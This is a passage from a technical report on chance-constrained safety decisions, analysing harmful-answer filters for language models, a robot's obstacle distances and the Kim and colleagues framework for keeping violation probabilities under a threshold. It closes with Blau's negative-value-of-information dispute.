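If the classifier gave a numerical score, the designer could do better than a random choice. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a method that calibrates separately on the labelled examples of each class. For the filter, the designer would use only answers known to be harmful and set the cutoff so that about 1% of them pass. This cutoff doesn't depend on the proportion of harmful answers in ordinary use. Ordinary conformal predictors pool the classes, and *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) notes that they guarantee only the average error rate over all labels.

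### The obstacle after a sensor reading

Suppose the sensor's error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m, whatever the true distance. The prior for the obstacle is still normal with a mean of 10 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. Bayes' rule then gives another normal distribution, whose mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the reading. The weights are proportional to one over the variance, so the prior gets 1/4 and the reading gets 1:

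posterior mean = (10 × 1/4 + o × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 2 + 0.8o,

posterior standard deviation = 1/√(1/4 + 1) ≈ 0.894.

The per-estimate constraint at r = 1% has the same form as the earlier limit, with the posterior in place of the prior:

u ≤ 2 + 0.8o − 2.326 × 0.894 ≈ 0.8o − 0.08.

A reading of 10 m raises the limit from 5.35 m to 7.92 m. The expected position stays the same, but the reading reduces the uncertainty about it, so the safety margin shrinks from 4.65 m to 2.08 m. Readings below about 6.8 m, which occur about 7.5% of the time, make the limit lower than it was without a sensor. Yang and colleagues report a similar two-way adjustment in a study of anaesthetist staffing. With enough data, plans that accounted for the circumstances were less cautious when demand was low and gave more protection when it was high. But an estimate does not always improve performance. *Stochastic Programming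 and Decision Analysis* gives an example in which information has negative value under a chance constraint.

For a per-state guarantee, the robot can subtract a fixed margin from the reading and drive u = o − 2.326. It then hits the obstacle only if the sensor overstates the distance by more than 2.326 m. That has a probability of 1% wherever the obstacle stands. The posterior violation probability, however, varies a great deal from one reading to another:

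| Reading | Per-estimate limit | Drive under u = o − 2.326 | Posterior violation probability of that drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4.72 m | 3.67 m | 0.02% |
| 8 m | 6.32 m | 5.67 m | 0.1% |
| 10 m | 7.92 m | 7.67 m | 0.5% |
| 12 m | 9.52 m | 9.67 m | 1.6% |
| 14 m | 11.12 m | 11.67 m | 4.4% |

Obstacles at 14 m are uncommon under the prior, so a reading of 14 m is more likely to be too long than too short. When the reading is 14 m, the obstacle is at 13.2 m on average. The fixed margin does not adjust for this, so for any reading above about 11.2 m the robot drives farther than the per-estimate constraint allows.

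The rule u = 0.8o − 0.08 has the opposite weakness. It keeps the violation probability at 1% for every reading, but if the obstacle is at 5 m, the robot hits it 8.8% of the time because the prior pulls the robot's estimate towards 10 m. The obstacle is nearer than 5 m only 0.6% of the time. So neither the per-estimate constraint nor the per-state guarantee implies the other, although both rules have an overall violation probability of exactly 1%.

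A designer who wants both can have the robot compute the two distances and drive the shorter one, since shortening a drive never causes a collision. The average drive is then 7.59 m, compared with 7.92 m under the per-estimate rule alone.

### What can be argued for each

An operator who is responsible for the total number of harmful releases has a reason to prefer the overall constraint, because it permits the most releases for a given number of harmful ones. It is also the easiest to check, because the operator only has to count violations over many cases and does not need to compute a posterior for any of them. Vovk notes that standard statistical methods estimate unconditional error rates well.

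There may also be no decision that meets the per-estimate constraint. Charnes and Kirby thought this quite likely for some observations, and they let the required probability depend on what the planner has observed. A system with a default action, such as the filter, which can always withhold an answer, avoids the problem by falling back on that action when nothing else is allowed. The objection has more force for a system like a car at speed, which may have no action that is safe enough.

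The case for the per-estimate constraint is that the system has the estimate when it acts. The person who receives a flagged answer faces a 27.9% chance of harm, and the safety of the other 9,320 answers does not reduce that risk. The overall constraint lets low risk at one estimate offset high risk at another, which is similar to the offsetting that Peng and colleagues criticized in average cost limits. In the filter, switching from the per-estimate rule to the overall rule adds 232 harmless answers and 90 harmful ones. Few operators would knowingly accept that exchange. They could also prevent it by lowering the overall threshold to 0.1%, but to find that figure they would need to know how the classifier divides the answers.

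Zhitnikov and Indelman propose an intermediate constraint for robots that plan several steps ahead. Each future observation leads to its own posterior, and the plan must leave the robot safe enough under most of these posteriors. A second threshold sets the share that may fail. If that share is zero, every posterior must pass. A larger share can undo much of the protection. For example, flagged answers are 6.8% of all candidates, so a filter allowed to exceed the limit for 7% of its estimates could release every answer it receives.

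The per-state guarantee is most useful when nobody can be confident in the prior. People seeking harmful answers from a language model can raise the share of harmful candidates from one day to the next, but a bound on how often each harmful answer gets through does not depend on that share. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, requires a similar guarantee for sound statistical inference, namely that a method should rarely give strong support to a false claim, whatever the truth is. He quotes the statisticians Cox and Hinkley, who reject any procedure that would mislead most of the time in some possible state of the world.

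But the guarantee has a drawback when prior knowledge is good. At 1% it makes the filter withhold thousands of answers that are almost certainly harmless, and after a reading of 14 m it lets the robot take more than four times the intended risk. Martin himself thinks anyone with genuine prior information should use it. A designer can also set a different limit for each state. Vovk's example is a spam filter, where letting spam through usually does much less harm than discarding a real message.

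### Riskier subgroups that share an estimate

The per-estimate constraint limits the average probability of harm over all inputs that share an estimate. For unflagged answers, that average is 0.107% over 9,320 answers. Suppose 100 of them are about chemistry, and 5 of those are harmful. Each unflagged chemistry answer then has a 5% probability of being harmful, and each of the others about 0.05%. A filter that uses only the label releases all 9,320 answers and still meets the per-estimate constraint at 1%. If the estimate also included the topic, the filter would have to withhold the chemistry answers.

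A coarse estimate can also lead the filter to withhold safe answers. Suppose 200 of the 680 flagged answers are about first aid and only one of those is harmful, so their violation probability is 0.5%. The filter still withholds all 200, because they have the same label as much more dangerous answers.

The averaging proof also shows that a rule that meets the limit for every combination of label and topic meets it for every label. The reverse is not always true, so each further detail in the estimate makes the constraint more demanding for a given rule. If the estimate included everything that determines the state, every violation probability would be 0 or 1, and the constraint would again require safety in every case.

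Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong 10% of the time for men and never for women. He remarks that both groups could object to calling 5% the probability of error. If the predictor doesn't condition on sex, its guarantee doesn't rule out this difference in error rates.

Numerical scores have the same problem. A score is calibrated if, for instance, 5% of the answers with a score of 5% are harmful. Some of those answers may still be far more likely to be harmful than others. *Beyond calibration* (2022) measures this variation among inputs with the same score, which it calls the grouping loss. Significant variation remained after calibration in both image and language models. For ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the grouping loss was larger than the error due to poor calibration. The grouping loss is difficult to measure because nobody knows the true probability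 for a single input, so the paper estimates a lower bound. This bound can show that a model's grouping loss is large, but not that it is small.

*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models' confidence scores. Some of it appeared between groups that the researchers had defined in advance by popularity. Because predefined groups may miss the real sources of variation, the researchers also used a decision tree to search for groups, and found substantial loss there too. A designer who tests a filter only on familiar topics could likewise miss a dangerous subgroup. A recent method, *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), learns how a classifier's errors vary between inputs from its internal features, without predefined groups. Part of its theory assumes that the learned pattern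 is exactly right, which is hard to verify for the same reason that grouping loss is hard to measure.

A state can also be too coarse, as when "harmful" covers both open insults and carefully disguised instructions. The classifier's 5% miss rate could be an average of 2% for the nine-tenths of harmful answers that are easy to recognize and 32% for the rest. An attacker would concentrate on the answers that are harder to recognize. The per-state guarantee still holds if the proportion of harmful answers changes, but it fails if the mix of kinds among them changes, unless the designer treats each kind as a separate state.

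### How much depends on the prior

If a share p of candidate answers is harmful, the probability that an unflagged answer is harmful is

0.05p / (0.05p + 0.95(1 − p)).

This reaches 1% when p is about 16%.

| Share of candidates that are harmful | Probability of harm if unflagged | Probability of harm if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.03% | 8.7% |
| 2% | 0.11% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 0.58% | 67.9% |
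| 20% | 1.30% | 82.6% |
| 30% | 2.21% | 89.1% |

If the prior is above about 16%, the per-estimate constraint at r = 1% forbids every release, so the classifier is useless for this purpose even though its error rates have not changed. The filter could release flagged answers only if the prior fell below about 0.05%. Between these two values, the filter releases unflagged answers and withholds flagged ones. A designer who is sure only that the prior lies between 0.1% and 10% can't estimate the risk of an unflagged answer to within a factor of 100, but still knows what the filter should do.

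A designer who takes the prior from a test set can easily choose one on the wrong side of the boundary. If the prior is 17.5%, the share of harmful answers in XSTest-Response, an unflagged answer has a 1.1% probability of being harmful, and the filter would withhold every answer, even on a service where only 2% of answers are harmful.

The rule that uses up the whole overall limit has no such slack. It releases half of all harmful answers, so its violation probability is p/2, which reaches the 1% limit when p is 2% and exceeds it for any higher p. The per-estimate rule releases one harmful answer in twenty, so its overall violation probability stays within 1% until p exceeds 20%.

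Martin says that guarantees of this kind are "generally only as meaningful as the postulated prior". He also points to a limit on how far estimates can move a prior. Averaged over all estimates, the posterior probability of harm equals the prior probability, so by Markov's inequality the posterior can reach 14 times the prior or more in at most one case in 14, or about 7%. The flagged answers come close to this bound, since 6.8% of candidates get a flag that raises the probability of harm from 2% to 27.9%. Martin considers the bound useful for people who believe their prior. It is a problem for people who chose their prior for convenience, because a possibility that starts with a low probability for no good reason will usually keep one.

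The robot's prior matters less after a reading, because the reading has four times the prior's weight. Suppose the designer assumes a mean distance of 10 m, but the mean in this building is 6 m. After a reading of 10 m, the correct posterior mean is 9.2 m instead of 10 m, and the drive of 7.92 m has a violation probability of about 7.6% instead of 1%. If the sensor error had a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the same mistake would shift the posterior mean by only 1 cm.

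## How does an AI system compute the violation probability from a classifier's output?

The examples so far have assumed the classifier's error rates and the prior, but a working system has to obtain both. Kim and colleagues describe a complete procedure in which the system counts its classifier's errors on labelled examples, takes the prior from the user, and passes the resulting posterior to an optimizer. They credit the core calculation to an earlier paper by Kim and Ahn (2023) about a self-driving car that may misread a traffic sign.

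### From counted errors to a decision

Suppose the sign ahead is a stop sign, a 30 km/h limit or a 60 km/h limit. The state s is the actual sign, and the estimate o is the reading that a neural network gives. The designer first collects pictures of signs whose meaning is known. Kim and colleagues call such examples internal test data, because the system keeps them and runs its own classifier on them. For each actual sign i and each reading j, it then computes a proportion:

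Pr(o = j | s = i) ≈ (test cases with state i and label j) / (test cases with state i).

Suppose the network classifies 0.1% of stop signs, 2% of 30 signs and 97% of 60 signs as "60". The user supplies the prior, which is how common each sign is on this kind of road. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with these rates to give the probability of each true sign when the network outputs "60".

| Actual sign | Prior | Share read as "60" | Product | Posterior after the reading "60" |
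|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.07% |
| 30 km/h | 50% | 2% | 0.0100 | 3.32% |
| 60 km/h | 30% | 97% | 0.2910 | 96.61% |

For each possible speed u, the optimizer adds up the posterior probabilities of the signs that forbid it:

Σ Pr(sᵢ | o) ≤ r, summed over the states sᵢ in which c(u; sᵢ) < 0.

Driving at 60 km/h is a violation under either of the first two signs, so its violation probability is 3.39%. Driving at 30 km/h is a violation only if the sign is a stop sign, which has a probability of 0.07%. At r = 1%, the car therefore drives at 30 km/h, even though 60 is very probably allowed. This is the same finite problem as the one with four obstacle distances, except that it uses the posterior instead of the prior. Kim and colleagues solve it with the same 0-or-1 variables. If no ordinary action satisfies the chance constraint, the system takes a default action.

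The test data need not contain the states in realistic proportions, because the system counts errors separately within each state. This saves labelling when one state is rare. To find 1,000 harmful answers among ordinary candidates, the designer of the answer filter would have to label about 50,000, but a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers gives the same two error rates. In that balanced set, 50 of the 1,000 unflagged answers are harmful, or 5%. Bayes' rule with the 2% prior corrects this to the same 0.107% as before. The test cases must still be typical of their state, so the harmful answers need the same mix of obvious and disguised harm as in ordinary use.

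The framework's appendix first describes r as a limit on the total probability that the system's actions break a requirement. But the optimizer's formula uses the posterior given the classifier's actual output, so it is a per-estimate constraint. This constraint is stricter than the limit on total probability and implies it, by the averaging argument given earlier.

The method also needs a finite number of states and labels. For the robot in the corridor, the designer would have to divide the distances into bands or ask a yes-or-no question about each proposed drive. Kim and colleagues say that when the relevant state is continuous, they cannot mathematically guarantee safety and can only reasonably expect a good enough classifier to keep the system safe.

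### Training the classifier for the decision

An ordinary classifier learns to give correct labels. In this framework it learns to give labels that let the optimizer act. The main term of the training loss for the robot experiment is

β × ln( max( p / r, 1 ) ),

where p is the computed posterior probability that an action is unsafe even though the classifier labels it safe. The term is zero once p is at or below the threshold. On its own it would tolerate a classifier that labels almost everything unsafe, so the loss also penalizes false alarms.

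Almost nothing here has the smooth slope that gradient-based training needs. The label flips suddenly, the counts go up in whole numbers, and the optimizer's preferred action can jump when the posterior changes slightly. For the jumping action, Kim and colleagues extend an existing trick. Let L(u) be the loss from action u, let J(u) be the optimizer's cost, and let P(u) be a heavy penalty for breaking the constraints. They replace the loss of the chosen action with

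(1/λ) × [ min over u of ( λL(u) + J(u) + P(u) ) − min over u of ( J(u) + P(u) ) ].

The second minimum occurs at the action u\* that the optimizer chooses. If λ is small, adding λL(u) hardly affects the choice, so the first minimum is larger by about λL(u\*), and dividing the difference between the minima by λ gives about L(u\*). Each minimum changes continuously with the model's continuous outputs, even where u\* jumps. For the counts, the program adds or removes one test case, recomputes the loss, and uses the change in loss in place of a slope.

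### Counting errors pessimistically

The classifier now trains on the same examples used to measure its errors, so the measured error rates will tend to be too low. The usual remedy is to hold some data back. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a candidate model on one part of the data and tests it on another. Kim and colleagues instead reuse the data and count the errors pessimistically, an approach they call conservative testing.

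A classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest score. Conservative testing asks what would happen if the scores were slightly different. For a margin ξ, it considers every list of scores within distance ξ of the actual one. A test case counts towards p⁺ for a label if at least one of those lists would produce the label, and towards p⁻ only if all of them would. A borderline case thus counts towards p⁺ for two labels and towards p⁻ for neither. The upper bound on the posterior is

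p⁺(o | sᵢ) × Pr(sᵢ) / Σₖ p⁻(o | sₖ) × Pr(sₖ).

In the balanced test set for the filter, the classifier fails to flag 50 of the 1,000 harmful answers. Suppose that 15 of those 50 only just escaped a flag, and that another 10 harmful answers only just received one. Then p⁺(unflagged | harmful) is 6% and p⁻(unflagged | harmful) is 3.5%. Suppose also that 20 of the 950 unflagged harmless answers were borderline, so p⁻(unflagged | harmless) is 93%. The bound on the probability that an unflagged answer is harmful is

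(0.06 × 0.02) / (0.035 × 0.02 + 0.93 × 0.98) ≈ 0.132%,

compared with 0.107% from the plain counts. At r = 0.12%, a filter that used the plain counts would release unflagged answers, and one that used the bound would withhold them. The formula is a little looser than it has to be, since it takes the miss rate as 6% above the line and 3.5% below it. For a common state the result can even exceed 100%.

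How large ξ must be depends on how well the test data cover the possible inputs. Kim and colleagues call a data set ζ-informative if, for every subset of its cases, the inputs within distance ζ of that subset have a total probability at least as large as the subset's share of the data. With 1,000 test cases, for example, the inputs within ζ of any 50 of them must have a total probability of at least 5%. The data can be reused because the condition holds for every subset, including the test cases on one side of whatever boundary the classifier learns. Better coverage means a smaller ζ, which permits a smaller ξ and a less cautious bound. Kim and colleagues prove that ζ shrinks towards zero as the data set grows, provided the inputs in each state form one connected region.

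Under further conditions, they prove that any action that satisfies the conservative constraint also satisfies the true one. The proof assumes that the user's prior is correct and that ξ is large enough. They acknowledge that in practice, including in their own experiments, ξ is chosen to limit overfitting without hurting performance much, and may be smaller than the theory requires. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the systems they tested satisfy the true constraint.

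### Moving the threshold after training

A classifier with two labels gives only two posteriors, so changing the threshold r changes a filter's decisions only when r crosses one of them. With posteriors of 0.107% and 27.9%, every r between those values leads to the same decisions, and any r below 0.107% makes the filter withhold everything. To get intermediate behaviour without retraining, Kim and colleagues add a constant to one of the classifier's scores, a method they call bias correction. The system reclassifies the internal test data with the new scores, recomputes the posterior, and adjusts the constant until the posterior is close to r.

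At r = 0.05%, the program lowers the cutoff score for "harmless" so that the classifier flags more answers. If the classifier then missed 2% of harmful answers and flagged 15% of harmless ones, the posterior probability that an unflagged answer is harmful would be 0.048%. This is below r, so the filter could keep operating.

The correction also works in the other direction, where it reduces protection. At r = 1% the unflagged answers are well within the limit, so the program raises the cutoff score for "harmless" until 1% of the unflagged answers are harmful. Since only 2% of all candidates are harmful, the filter has to let through nearly half of the harmful answers to reach that figure, almost as many as under the overall constraint. The per-estimate constraint looked much more protective earlier only because the boundary between the labels was fixed at a cautious place. Once the designer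 can move the boundary, a per-estimate constraint on two labels gives hardly more protection than an overall one. An operator who wants to keep the earlier protection has to set r near 0.1%.

### A robot among hazards

The most striking results come from SafetyGym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI made for research on safe reinforcement learning. A small robot must reach one goal after another without entering hazard zones. It receives 60 numbers from simulated distance and motion sensors and chooses a forward force and a turning speed. Kim and colleagues call an action unsafe if the robot enters a hazard within the next 60 actions.

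They began with robots trained by two standard methods. PPO pursues the goals and ignores the hazards, while PPO-Lag adds an adjustable penalty to keep the average cost of hazards under a limit. They ran these robots in simulation to collect 5 million safe and 5 million unsafe examples for each method. They then trained the robot's policy together with a small safety classifier at a threshold of 0.01%. Before each move, the system runs the classifier on a grid of possible actions, removes those labelled unsafe, and picks one of the rest at random, in proportion to how much the policy favours it. If no actions are left, the robot slows down or stops.

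In the test, each robot took 10 million actions. At very low thresholds, the version built on PPO-Lag had 3 collisions, while plain PPO-Lag had between 1,000 and 3,000 at the same level of reward. Gathering the examples took 300 to 500 million simulated steps, so Kim and colleagues also trained the plain methods for three times as long to make the comparison fair. Chance can't explain the gap, because with 3 collisions observed, the expected number could plausibly be as high as 9, which is still less than a hundredth of 1,000.

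It is less clear which part of the framework led to the better results. The simplified versions tested for comparison did worse, but they lacked conservative testing, the special loss and the further training of the policy all at once.

The collision count also can't be compared directly with the threshold, because the threshold limits the probability that an action leads to a hazard within 60 steps, and a single collision can make up to 60 earlier actions unsafe. Three collisions could therefore mean up to 180 unsafe actions, which is 0.0018% of the 10 million rather than 0.00003%. For plain PPO-Lag, the same conversion gives an upper bound of 0.6% to 1.8%. Kim and colleagues record a violation rate in the right units, but they leave out every step on which the robot took the default action. If the robot brakes for 60 steps and still slides into a hazard, the collision isn't included in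 that rate, so the number of collisions is better evidence here.

The violation probability also depends on the prior, which Kim and colleagues set to 50% for each state during training. For the tests, the appendix lists 15% safe and 85% unsafe for the PPO robot, and 9% safe and 91% unsafe for the main PPO-Lag robot. These priors are extremely cautious if taken literally, but the two numbers may be in the wrong order. If collecting 5 million unsafe examples took 300 to 500 million steps, with one example recorded every ten steps, then only 10% to 17% of the recorded examples were unsafe. For the PPO-Lag robot, swapping the numbers changes the computed violation probability of a low-risk action by a factor of about 100, so it is hard to say what a nominal threshold of 0.001% meant in this experiment, although the collision results are the same either way.

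A simulator also gives designers advantages they would not have with real cars. It labels every example correctly, and the robot can run into hazards as often as the designers like without doing any damage. They can replace old examples as the policy changes, which matters because whether an action is unsafe depends on what the robot does over the following 60 steps.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

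For text, the policy was OPT-1.3B, a small, older language model trained with PPO-Lag. It generated 16 candidate answers to each prompt. A classifier built on the smaller OPT-350M labelled each candidate, and the system picked at random among those whose posterior bound was within the threshold. If none passed, it gave a stock refusal. The classifier was trained at a threshold of 0.1%, with 688,908 internal test examples.

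The framework gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than PPO-Lag alone. It also beat a simple filter with an ordinarily trained classifier when both classifiers were fine-tuned with LoRA, which adjusts few parameters. Against an ordinary classifier with full fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues describe their result only as competitive, so a conventional filter did about as well in this experiment. However, the filter's designer would have to find the right cutoff by trial rather than set it in advance. Kim and colleagues report that their framework kept the rate of unsafe answers below the chosen threshold.

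"Unsafe" in that sentence means unsafe according to a 7-billion-parameter cost model, trained on people's judgements for Safe RLHF. This model labelled the test examples, guided the training of the policy and graded the final answers. The experiment therefore shows that a small classifier can keep the share of answers that the cost model classifies as harmful within a limit. If 1% of the answers that the cost model passes are in fact harmful, a system that meets r = 0.1% according to the cost model releases about 1.1% harmful answers, eleven times the limit, and the test would not detect this.

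The size of the test matters too. Kim and colleagues give running times for an evaluation on 800 prompts. If their safety results come from the same prompts, the sample is too small to confirm a threshold of 0.1%, because the true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as 0.37% even if none of the 800 answers were unsafe.

The posterior that the system computes can also differ from the probability that the answer it releases is harmful. The posterior is the probability that a candidate is harmful given its own label, but the released answer isn't a typical unflagged candidate. Consider the earlier invented classifier, with its 5% error rates, and suppose that all 16 candidates are harmful for 2% of prompts and none are harmful for the rest. An unflagged candidate then has a 0.107% probability of being harmful. But for each of those 2% of prompts, the classifier has 16 chances to miss a harmful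 candidate. If its errors are independent, it misses at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, and the system then releases a harmful answer. About 1.1% of all prompts receive one, which is ten times the computed probability and above a threshold of 1%.

This is the worst case. The effect vanishes if the classifier judges all the candidates for a prompt the same way. The reported results suggest that the effect was small in the experiment or that the pessimistic counting offset it. A designer can avoid the problem by measuring errors on the answers the whole system releases instead of on single candidates.

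### Production with separate test data

In the third experiment, a company makes four products and must stop producing any product whose demand is low. Hourly records of electricity use and weather in New York, scaled from 0 to 10, stand in for demand. The system forecasts demand from the past 24 hours, and a violation occurs when it plans to make a product whose demand turns out to be below 3. Over 100 repetitions with different prices and material limits, the framework earned more than the three simpler planning methods, especially where violations were rare, and its violation rate stayed under the threshold.

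In addition to conservative testing, Kim and colleagues split their data by year. They trained on 2020, used 2021 as internal test data during training, took fresh internal test data from 2022, and evaluated the result on 2023. They say that the 8,760 hours in a year were too little data to overcome the leak between training and testing with a reasonable ξ. Many real applications will have no more data, so the conventional split may be the part of the work that designers can most easily copy. One leak remained, because the prior was the share of low demand over all four years, including the test year, and a company planning its production wouldn't have the next year's figures.

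### How much data the theory asks for

Kim and colleagues also prove what they call a scaling law for safety. Let α be the largest acceptable rate for both kinds of error, unsafe actions labelled safe and safe actions labelled unsafe. The expected number of test examples needed is at most

A × α^(−2n),

where A is a constant and n is the number of dimensions of the input.

The proof uses a simple classifier that labels an input safe if it lies within distance ζ of a safe test example. If the examples cover the whole space at that distance, the classifier can err only in a strip of width ζ along the border between safe and unsafe. The probability of landing in the strip is roughly proportional to ζ, so halving the error means halving ζ. Covering an n-dimensional space takes about ζ^(−n) balls of radius ζ. A random example lands in any given ball with a probability of about ζⁿ, so hitting that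 ball takes about ζ^(−n) examples. Multiplying the number of balls by the number of examples needed for each gives a total of about ζ^(−2n) examples.

That multiplication overestimates the number of examples needed, because examples for all the balls can be collected at the same time. The standard calculation for collecting at least one example in each ball gives ζ^(−n) times a logarithm, which roughly halves the exponent. The number is still enormous when the input has many dimensions.

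| Dimensions of the input | Growth in data per halving of the error, published bound | The same with the sharper count, ignoring the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 10 | about 1 million times | about 1,000 times |
| 60 | about 10³⁶ times | about 10¹⁸ times |

The last row is for the SafetyGym robot and leaves out its two action dimensions, which the proof also counts. These figures are upper bounds, and real sensor readings probably vary in far fewer than 60 independent ways, so a real system may need much less data. In that case, the theorem doesn't explain why the system works. Kim and colleagues trained the robot with between 10,000 and 10 million examples and found that a combined score for reward and safety improved steadily as the number of examples grew. With the same thousandfold increase in data, the published bound on the error at n = 60 falls by only about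 6%.

In these runs, Kim and colleagues also reduced the margin ξ as the data grew. They set it to 100,000 divided by the number of examples, so it fell from 10 to 0.01. Part of the improvement may therefore come from counting less pessimistically. The coverage argument doesn't justify shrinking the margin so fast. If the inputs filled all 62 dimensions, a thousand times as many examples would reduce the distance between neighbours by only about a tenth.

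The proof also assumes that every combination of input and action is either definitely safe or definitely unsafe. This isn't strictly true in SafetyGym, because the robot picks its later actions partly at random, so the same first move can lead to a hazard one time and not the next. More examples can't remove that uncertainty. The same is true of any system whose sensors miss something that affects safety.

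### The limits that Kim and colleagues state

Kim and colleagues say that the framework needs enough data to perform well and that its guarantees depend on how representative those data are. The framework also takes more computation. In SafetyGym, the efficient version roughly doubled training time and running time. For text, answering took 18% longer, after a one-time run of about 40 minutes over the test data. Performance may suffer when bias correction moves the threshold far from its value in training.

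They also warn that attacks unlike anything in the test data could threaten the guarantee, and they propose to keep updating both the test data and the prior. If attackers send more harmful requests of a familiar kind, a higher prior is the right correction. But if attackers find a disguise that makes the classifier miss 50% of disguised requests instead of 5%, the error rate counted from the old test data is too low. The filter will then understate the risk of an unflagged answer about tenfold until someone has collected and labelled enough examples of the new attack.

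## Can better information lower performance under a chance constraint?

Under a chance constraint, adding a free classifier or sensor to a system may make it perform worse, even though a designer would expect it to perform at least as well as before. R. A. Blau gave an example in 1974, in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, and researchers argued for more than a decade about what it meant.

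### What free information is worth

Decision analysts value information by how much it improves the decision. Let V(u; s) be the value of decision u in state s. Without information, the designer picks the single decision with the highest expected value. With an estimate o, the designer can pick a different decision for each o. The average gain is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

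EVSI = E[ max over u of E( V(u; s) | o ) ] − max over u of E( V(u; s) ).

The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the gain from learning the state itself:

EVPI = E[ max over u of V(u; s) ] − max over u of E( V(u; s) ).

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives both formulas for decisions such as those in health care, where a proposed study has to be worth more than it costs.

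To apply them to the answer filter, drop the chance constraint for a moment and put a price on harm. Each withheld answer costs 1 and each harmful release costs 20. Releasing an answer that is harmful with probability p then costs 20p on average, so the filter should release it whenever p is at most 5%. For 10,000 candidates, of which 200 are harmful, the results are:

| What the filter knows | Answers withheld | Harmful answers released | Total cost |
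|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 2% prior | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |
| The classifier's label | 680 | 10 | 880 |
| The true state | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The label saves 3,120 and perfect knowledge saves 3,800. Neither figure can be negative, because a designer who is free to choose any rule can ignore the information. EVPI is never smaller than EVSI, because anyone who knows the state can simulate the noisy estimate and act on that. Information is worth nothing if no possible result would change the decision (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020, *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*).

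### The same filter with a limit instead of a price

The filter makes the same decisions as before if the price is replaced by a per-estimate constraint at r = 5% and performance is measured by the number of answers released. With no classifier, it may release everything, because only 2% of answers are harmful, which is below the 5% limit. With the classifier, it has to withhold the flagged answers, which have a 27.9% chance of being harmful, so it releases 93.2% of candidates. With perfect knowledge, it releases 98%.

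So the EVSI is −6.8 percentage points and the EVPI is −2. Harmful releases fall from 2% of candidates to 0.1% with sample information and to zero with perfect information. The score does not reflect this improvement, whereas the earlier score, with its penalty of 20, did.

In Blau's example the order is different: 0 > EVSI > EVPI, so perfect information lowers performance more than partial information does. The filter can produce this order too. If a classifier flags half of the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones, the filter withholds 100 answers and releases the other 9,900, about 1% of which are harmful. This classifier lowers the release rate by one percentage point, and perfect knowledge lowers it by two. The original classifier lowers it more than perfect knowledge does only because of its 490 false alarms.

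The threshold matters as much as the classifier. At r = 1%, a filter without a classifier has to withhold everything, but with the original classifier it can release 93.2%.

Better information can shorten the robot's drive in the same way. In the earlier example, the obstacle is 12 m away with a probability of 90%, and 8, 5 or 2 m away otherwise. At r = 10%, a robot with no sensor is allowed to plan a 12 m drive every time, because the obstacle is nearer in only 10% of runs. A robot that knows the distance stops in time on every run and drives 11.5 m on average, which is 0.5 m less. At r = 3%, the robot without a sensor is allowed to plan a drive of at most 8 m, so knowing the distance adds 3.5 m.

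### Why the constraint becomes stricter

Before the label arrives, the filter must meet one constraint, on an average over all candidates. Afterwards it must meet two, one for flagged answers and one for unflagged answers. Releasing an answer regardless of its label easily met the single constraint, but it violates the constraint for flagged answers. The usual proof that free information can't lower performance assumes the designer can ignore the information, which the per-estimate constraint rules out.

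Pozzi and colleagues call a rule of this kind an epistemic constraint, because what it forbids depends on what the decision maker believes. If a rule instead forbids an action in a particular state, the designer can represent it by giving that action an infinite loss in that state, and the value of free information is still never negative. But assigning a loss to each action in each state can't represent a rule that depends on the probability of the state.

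Whether the label raises or lowers the average loss depends on the shape of the loss function. Let f(p) be the filter's loss on an answer that is harmful with probability p. If the loss counts only withheld answers, f is 0 up to p = 5% and 1 above it. The label replaces the prior of 2% with a posterior of either 0.107% or 27.9%, which average to 2%. This raises the average loss from 0 to 0.068. If releasing a harmful answer also adds 20 to the loss, f(p) is the smaller of 20p and 1, and the label lowers the average loss from 0.4 to 0.088.

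The second function is concave, which means that the loss at an average belief is never less than the average of the losses, but the step function is not. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) prove in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that, when there are finitely many states and a fixed rule turns each posterior into a decision, more informative data are guaranteed not to raise the expected loss if and only if the function is concave. Data count as more informative here if adding noise to them could produce the less informative data.

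Because of the jump at the threshold, trivial information can also greatly raise or lower performance. Suppose 4.9% of candidates are harmful, and a nearly uninformative signal moves the probability to 4.7% or 5.1% with equal chances. The filter then has to withhold half of the answers it could have released without the signal. If 5.1% are harmful and the signal moves the probability to 4.9% or 5.3%, the filter can release half of the answers instead of none. Pozzi and colleagues prove that information with almost no effect on beliefs can raise or lower performance by any amount up to the full size of such a jump.

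Under the overall constraint, the value of free information can't be negative. A rule that ignores the estimate has the same overall violation probability whether or not the system receives one, so any rule allowed without the estimate is still allowed with it. The same is true of a per-state guarantee. An unattractive feature of the overall constraint is that, at r = 5%, a filter with perfect information may still release all 10,000 answers, including 200 identified as harmful. Both EVSI and EVPI are zero because acting on the information wouldn't raise the score.

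Two years before Blau's article, Charnes and colleagues recommended their "clairvoyant" rules as a way to value information. These rules give a valid upper bound on performance under an overall constraint, but not under a per-estimate constraint, where a clairvoyant filter at r = 5% releases 200 fewer answers than a filter with no information.

### The dispute over Blau's example

Blau called the result an apparent dilemma and suggested a resolution. Charnes and Cooper, who had founded the method, replied in 1975 with *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They distinguished the claim that perfect information was worth less than sample information from the claim that both had negative value. They also objected to the wider conclusions about Bayesian and classical statistics that Blau drew from the example but, in their view, only hinted at.

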